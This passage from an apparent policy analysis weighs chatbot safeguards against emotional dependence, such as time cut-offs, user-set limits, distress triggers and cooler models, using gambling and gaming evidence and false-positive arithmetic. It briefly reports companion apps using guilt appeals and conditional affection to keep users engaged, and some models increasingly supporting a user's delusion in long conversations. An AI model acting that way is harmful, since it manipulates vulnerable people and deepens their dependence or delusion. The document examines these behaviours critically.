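A cap can be so high that it affects almost nobody. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied deposit limits at the betting company bwin. Only 160 of 47,000 customers (0.3%) exceeded them in two years, and those customers' gambling was slightly worse afterwards. People tend to reach a cap while their gambling is increasing, and the study had no similar customers without a cap, so it doesn't show that the cap made their gambling worse.

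The largest study of time limits is about China's restrictions on how long minors can play video games. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) used industry records from before and after the rules changed in 2019. According to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*, the data covered more than 7 billion hours of play, and heavy play was defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week.

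Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week after the change. The team had decided in advance to disregard any difference smaller than a doubling, so they don't consider this a meaningful rise. But heavy play showed no sign of the intended fall either, and an analysis of stricter rules introduced in 2021 gave similar results.

This is good evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about children. The records covered about 2.4 billion profiles, more than China's population, so many people must have had more than one. The analysis didn't separate minors from adults, so the much larger number of adult accounts could hide a fall among minors. A child who cut down from three hours a day to one wouldn't appear in the result, because neither amount counts as heavy play. The main lesson for California's limits on minors is that passing a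 rule may not change behaviour, especially if children can use an adult's account.

People can also respond to a cap by switching services. In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, reported in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, very few gambled elsewhere after reaching the company's monthly loss limit. The paper also cites a warning that higher-risk gamblers might move to less regulated companies.

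Switching is probably easier with chatbots, since anyone can open a free alternative within a minute. Someone attached to a particular companion may be less willing to switch, because a new one wouldn't know their history. The risk of switching is a reason to measure use across services and apply the same limits to competing companies. Limits can still help, because some people will take the interruption as a reason to stop.

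### How many people a time cut-off would flag wrongly

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change substantially as its methods improve. Heightened attachment also isn't necessarily emotional dependence. The figure is still useful for estimating the effect of a time cut-off.

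Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are emotionally reliant on a chatbot, and that a cut-off in daily minutes has 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Both accuracy figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for chatbots. The calculation is:

reliant users flagged = 1,500 × 0.70 = 1,050

other users flagged = 998,500 × 0.20 = 199,700

Only about 1 flag in 190 is correct, and the cut-off misses 450 reliant users. OpenAI compares its own detection system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is accurate.

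| Service and cut-off | Assumed sensitivity and specificity | Correct flags per million users | Wrong flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 0.15% reliant | 70% and 80% | 1,050 | 199,700 | 0.5% |
| Same chatbot, much higher cut-off | 40% and 99% | 600 | 9,985 | 5.7% |
| Companion app, 10% reliant | 70% and 80% | 70,000 | 180,000 | 28% |

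*The accuracy figures and the 10% rate are illustrative assumptions.*

A higher cut-off makes flags more reliable but misses more of the people it is meant to help. The same cut-off works much better on a companion app, if reliance is as common there as the example assumes. A single time limit for all chatbots is therefore hard to justify on accuracy grounds.

Whether 190 wrong flags for each correct one are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a reminder takes five seconds to dismiss, the wrongly flagged users lose a total of about 16 minutes for each reliant person it reaches. That is a small loss if the reminder does any good. But if reliant users responded like the gamblers who saw the longer pop-up, only about 15 of the 1,050 would stop. The reminder would also do more harm than this lost time if its wording distressed isolated people, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo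 fear.

For each reliant person it reached, a one-hour lockout would take a total of 190 hours of access away from wrongly flagged users. If one in 200 of those wrongly flagged users urgently needed the chatbot, perhaps because they were having suicidal thoughts when no therapist was available, the lockout would cut off about 1,000 people in urgent need, almost as many as the reliant users it reached. For half of the flags to be correct without losing sensitivity, the cut-off would need a specificity of about 99.9%, which is implausible for a measure as crude as minutes.

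Locking out users who are correctly flagged as emotionally dependent could still harm them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. A lockout would deliberately create the same situation for the people most likely to react badly.

### Fixed clocks and personal limits

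A company could choose among four designs, which need different amounts of information about the user.

| Design | What the company must record | Who it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | Times of messages | People who depend on short, frequent chats |
| Personal limit set by the user | Times of messages and the user's settings | People who never set a limit |
| Trigger based on distress or dependence | What people write | People who hide their distress |
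| Model that becomes less relationship-seeking or more challenging | Use over weeks or months, and possibly what people write | People who switch services |

A reminder or limit triggered after a fixed time is simple, intrudes least on privacy, and lets outsiders check that it works as described. Its main weakness is that long sessions aren't a good sign of dependence. Milton and colleagues suggest that how often young adults turn to chatbots, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better indicators.

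Long sessions can also be useful, which is an objection to interrupting them. A programmer may work with an AI system all day, and people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used chatbots for support when formal care was unavailable. The same study warns that a chatbot available at any hour can gradually displace therapy and friendships, so sessions that help at the time may still contribute to harm over a year. Letting people dismiss the interruption answers most of the objection. Exempting useful sessions would require the company to judge what a conversation is about, which would remove the privacy advantage of a reminder based only on time.

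Limits that users set themselves respect autonomy best because users decide how much is too much. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes two such controls, quiet hours and a reminder after a chosen amount of time, both of which users can dismiss. Anthropic consulted digital wellbeing researchers on the feature but reports no data on whether it changes behaviour.

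The best evidence for personal limits comes from a gambling experiment with 59 students, described in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. The students set a spending limit before playing a virtual slot machine. Of those who saw a pop-up reminder, 90% kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The effect is large, but the sample was small, and it is easier to keep to a limit set a few minutes earlier in a laboratory than to keep to one at home.

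Records from real gamblers are harder to interpret. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* followed 104,413 customers of the Norwegian betting company Norsk Rikstoto. Those who set limits of up to 5,000 kroner in 2021 spent an average of 7,885 kroner in 2023, compared with 12,320 for those who set no limit. But cautious people choose low limits and might have spent less anyway. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* points out that even a randomised trial of a prompt to set a limit doesn't test the limit itself. To test that, researchers would have to assign the limits at random.

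People who most need a personal limit may never set one, or may set one during the day and dismiss it at 2 a.m. A company could offer a limit that the user can't lift until morning. The 190 wrong flags wouldn't be a problem for this kind of lockout, because the user would have requested it. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as access to crisis support.

### Triggers based on distress or dependence

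A system that responds to signs of distress rather than time spent can avoid interrupting a programmer in a long session and still respond to someone in trouble after ten minutes. OpenAI says it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better and to encourage contact with other people when users seem emotionally reliant on it. It estimates that the update cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in recent use. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, where it had previously acknowledged problems.

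These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less dependent. They also rely on subjective judgements, and clinicians rating the same replies agreed only 71–77% of the time. Someone who is told to see friends might do so, feel rejected, or look for a chatbot that doesn't mention it. A trial would have to follow users for weeks to find out how they respond.

OpenAI has also described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so this kind of safeguard needn't make the product worse for other users. But the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't address users who are becoming steadily more dependent but show no sign of danger to themselves or anyone else.

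Privacy is the strongest objection to this design. The system must infer a person's mental state from what they write, and a record of those inferences could be as sensitive as a medical file. But the chatbot already processes every message to reply, so much of the added intrusion comes from storing the inference or telling someone else. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, for example, announced notifications to parents when the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Such a notification could save a life, but a false alarm could damage the teenager's trust in both the chatbot and the parent.

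A sensible compromise would be to set different standards of evidence for different responses. Weak signs of distress might justify a gentler reply, which does little harm if the system is wrong. Alerting another person should require much stronger evidence. The company could also delete its inferences quickly and tell users in advance what it looks for.

### A chatbot that becomes cooler or more sceptical

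A company could make its chatbot less relationship-seeking as a person's use accumulates, instead of interrupting them. No published trial seems to have tested this. The closest evidence is from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which warm models led one more person in 23 to show signs of dependency than cold models did. Participants rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful, so making a chatbot colder need not make it less useful.

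But each participant talked to a model with the same setting for the whole month, so the trial didn't test what happens when a familiar chatbot changes. Since attachment peaked at moderate warmth, making a very warm companion slightly cooler could increase it. Fewer signs of dependency wouldn't necessarily mean better health, because warmth had no detectable effect on well-being.

Abrupt changes can be painful. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year, while isolated and under stress. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. If success were measured only by reduced usage, this would count as a complete success. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changes in a companion's behaviour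 could distress people who had grown used to its affection.

Reducing a model's warmth gradually might lessen users' distress, but doing it secretly would be manipulative. The company could explain its policy before users become attached, warn them of any later change, and help them find other support. It could also avoid the problem by starting with a less relationship-seeking model, so there is less warmth to remove.

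Some users reject the aim of these measures. In *Regulating Attachment*, the blogger consciousartifact criticises a $100,000 OpenAI grant for research on "love regulation interventions" for people with AI companions. The blogger argues that the study's real purpose is to regulate attachment and that this threatens emotional autonomy. Adults are generally free to form attachments that others consider unwise, and a company needs a better reason than disapproval to override their choices.

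The objection that limits interfere with autonomy is strong when an adult has chosen a warm companion, understands what it is, and is living well, but weaker when the product undermines that choice. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, that significantly increased engagement. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them or made love conditional on their investment. Removing such messages would interfere less with autonomy than a time limit, and wouldn't require the company to decide how many hours are too many.

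Developers could also make chatbots more willing to challenge people, mainly to reduce delusions. An honest answer to Allan Brooks's first request for a reality check might have helped him more than any reminder. But a novelist or a scientist with an unusual theory may not want an argument after three hours of work. The chatbot could instead ask for evidence or suggest an independent test, which is useful to a scientist and may help someone who is losing touch with reality.

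Waiting for use to accumulate could make this harder, because some models become more likely to support a delusion as a conversation gets longer. A company could instead have a second copy of the model assess the user's main claim without seeing the earlier replies, much as Gemini did when Brooks consulted it. This idea would also need testing.

### Companies' interest in engagement

OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, but it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A break reminder has almost no effect on that measure, because someone who stops at midnight and returns the next day still counts as a daily user. A safeguard that led people to use ChatGPT less often would lower the figures, even if it helped those people.

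Companies also have financial reasons to limit use. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee costs more to serve the longer they talk, and harmed users can sue. Companies may therefore be willing to discourage very long sessions while still encouraging a daily habit, which would help people who talk all night more than people who talk for a while every evening.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that companies bear moral responsibility when chatbot use leads to harm because, unlike a novelist, they can monitor how people use their products and change the products after release. They could therefore run the missing trials more easily than anyone else, but they have little reason to publish a result showing that their reminders don't work. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends passing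 laws that require transparency, so that outsiders can judge the evidence, and reviewing each law's effects afterward.
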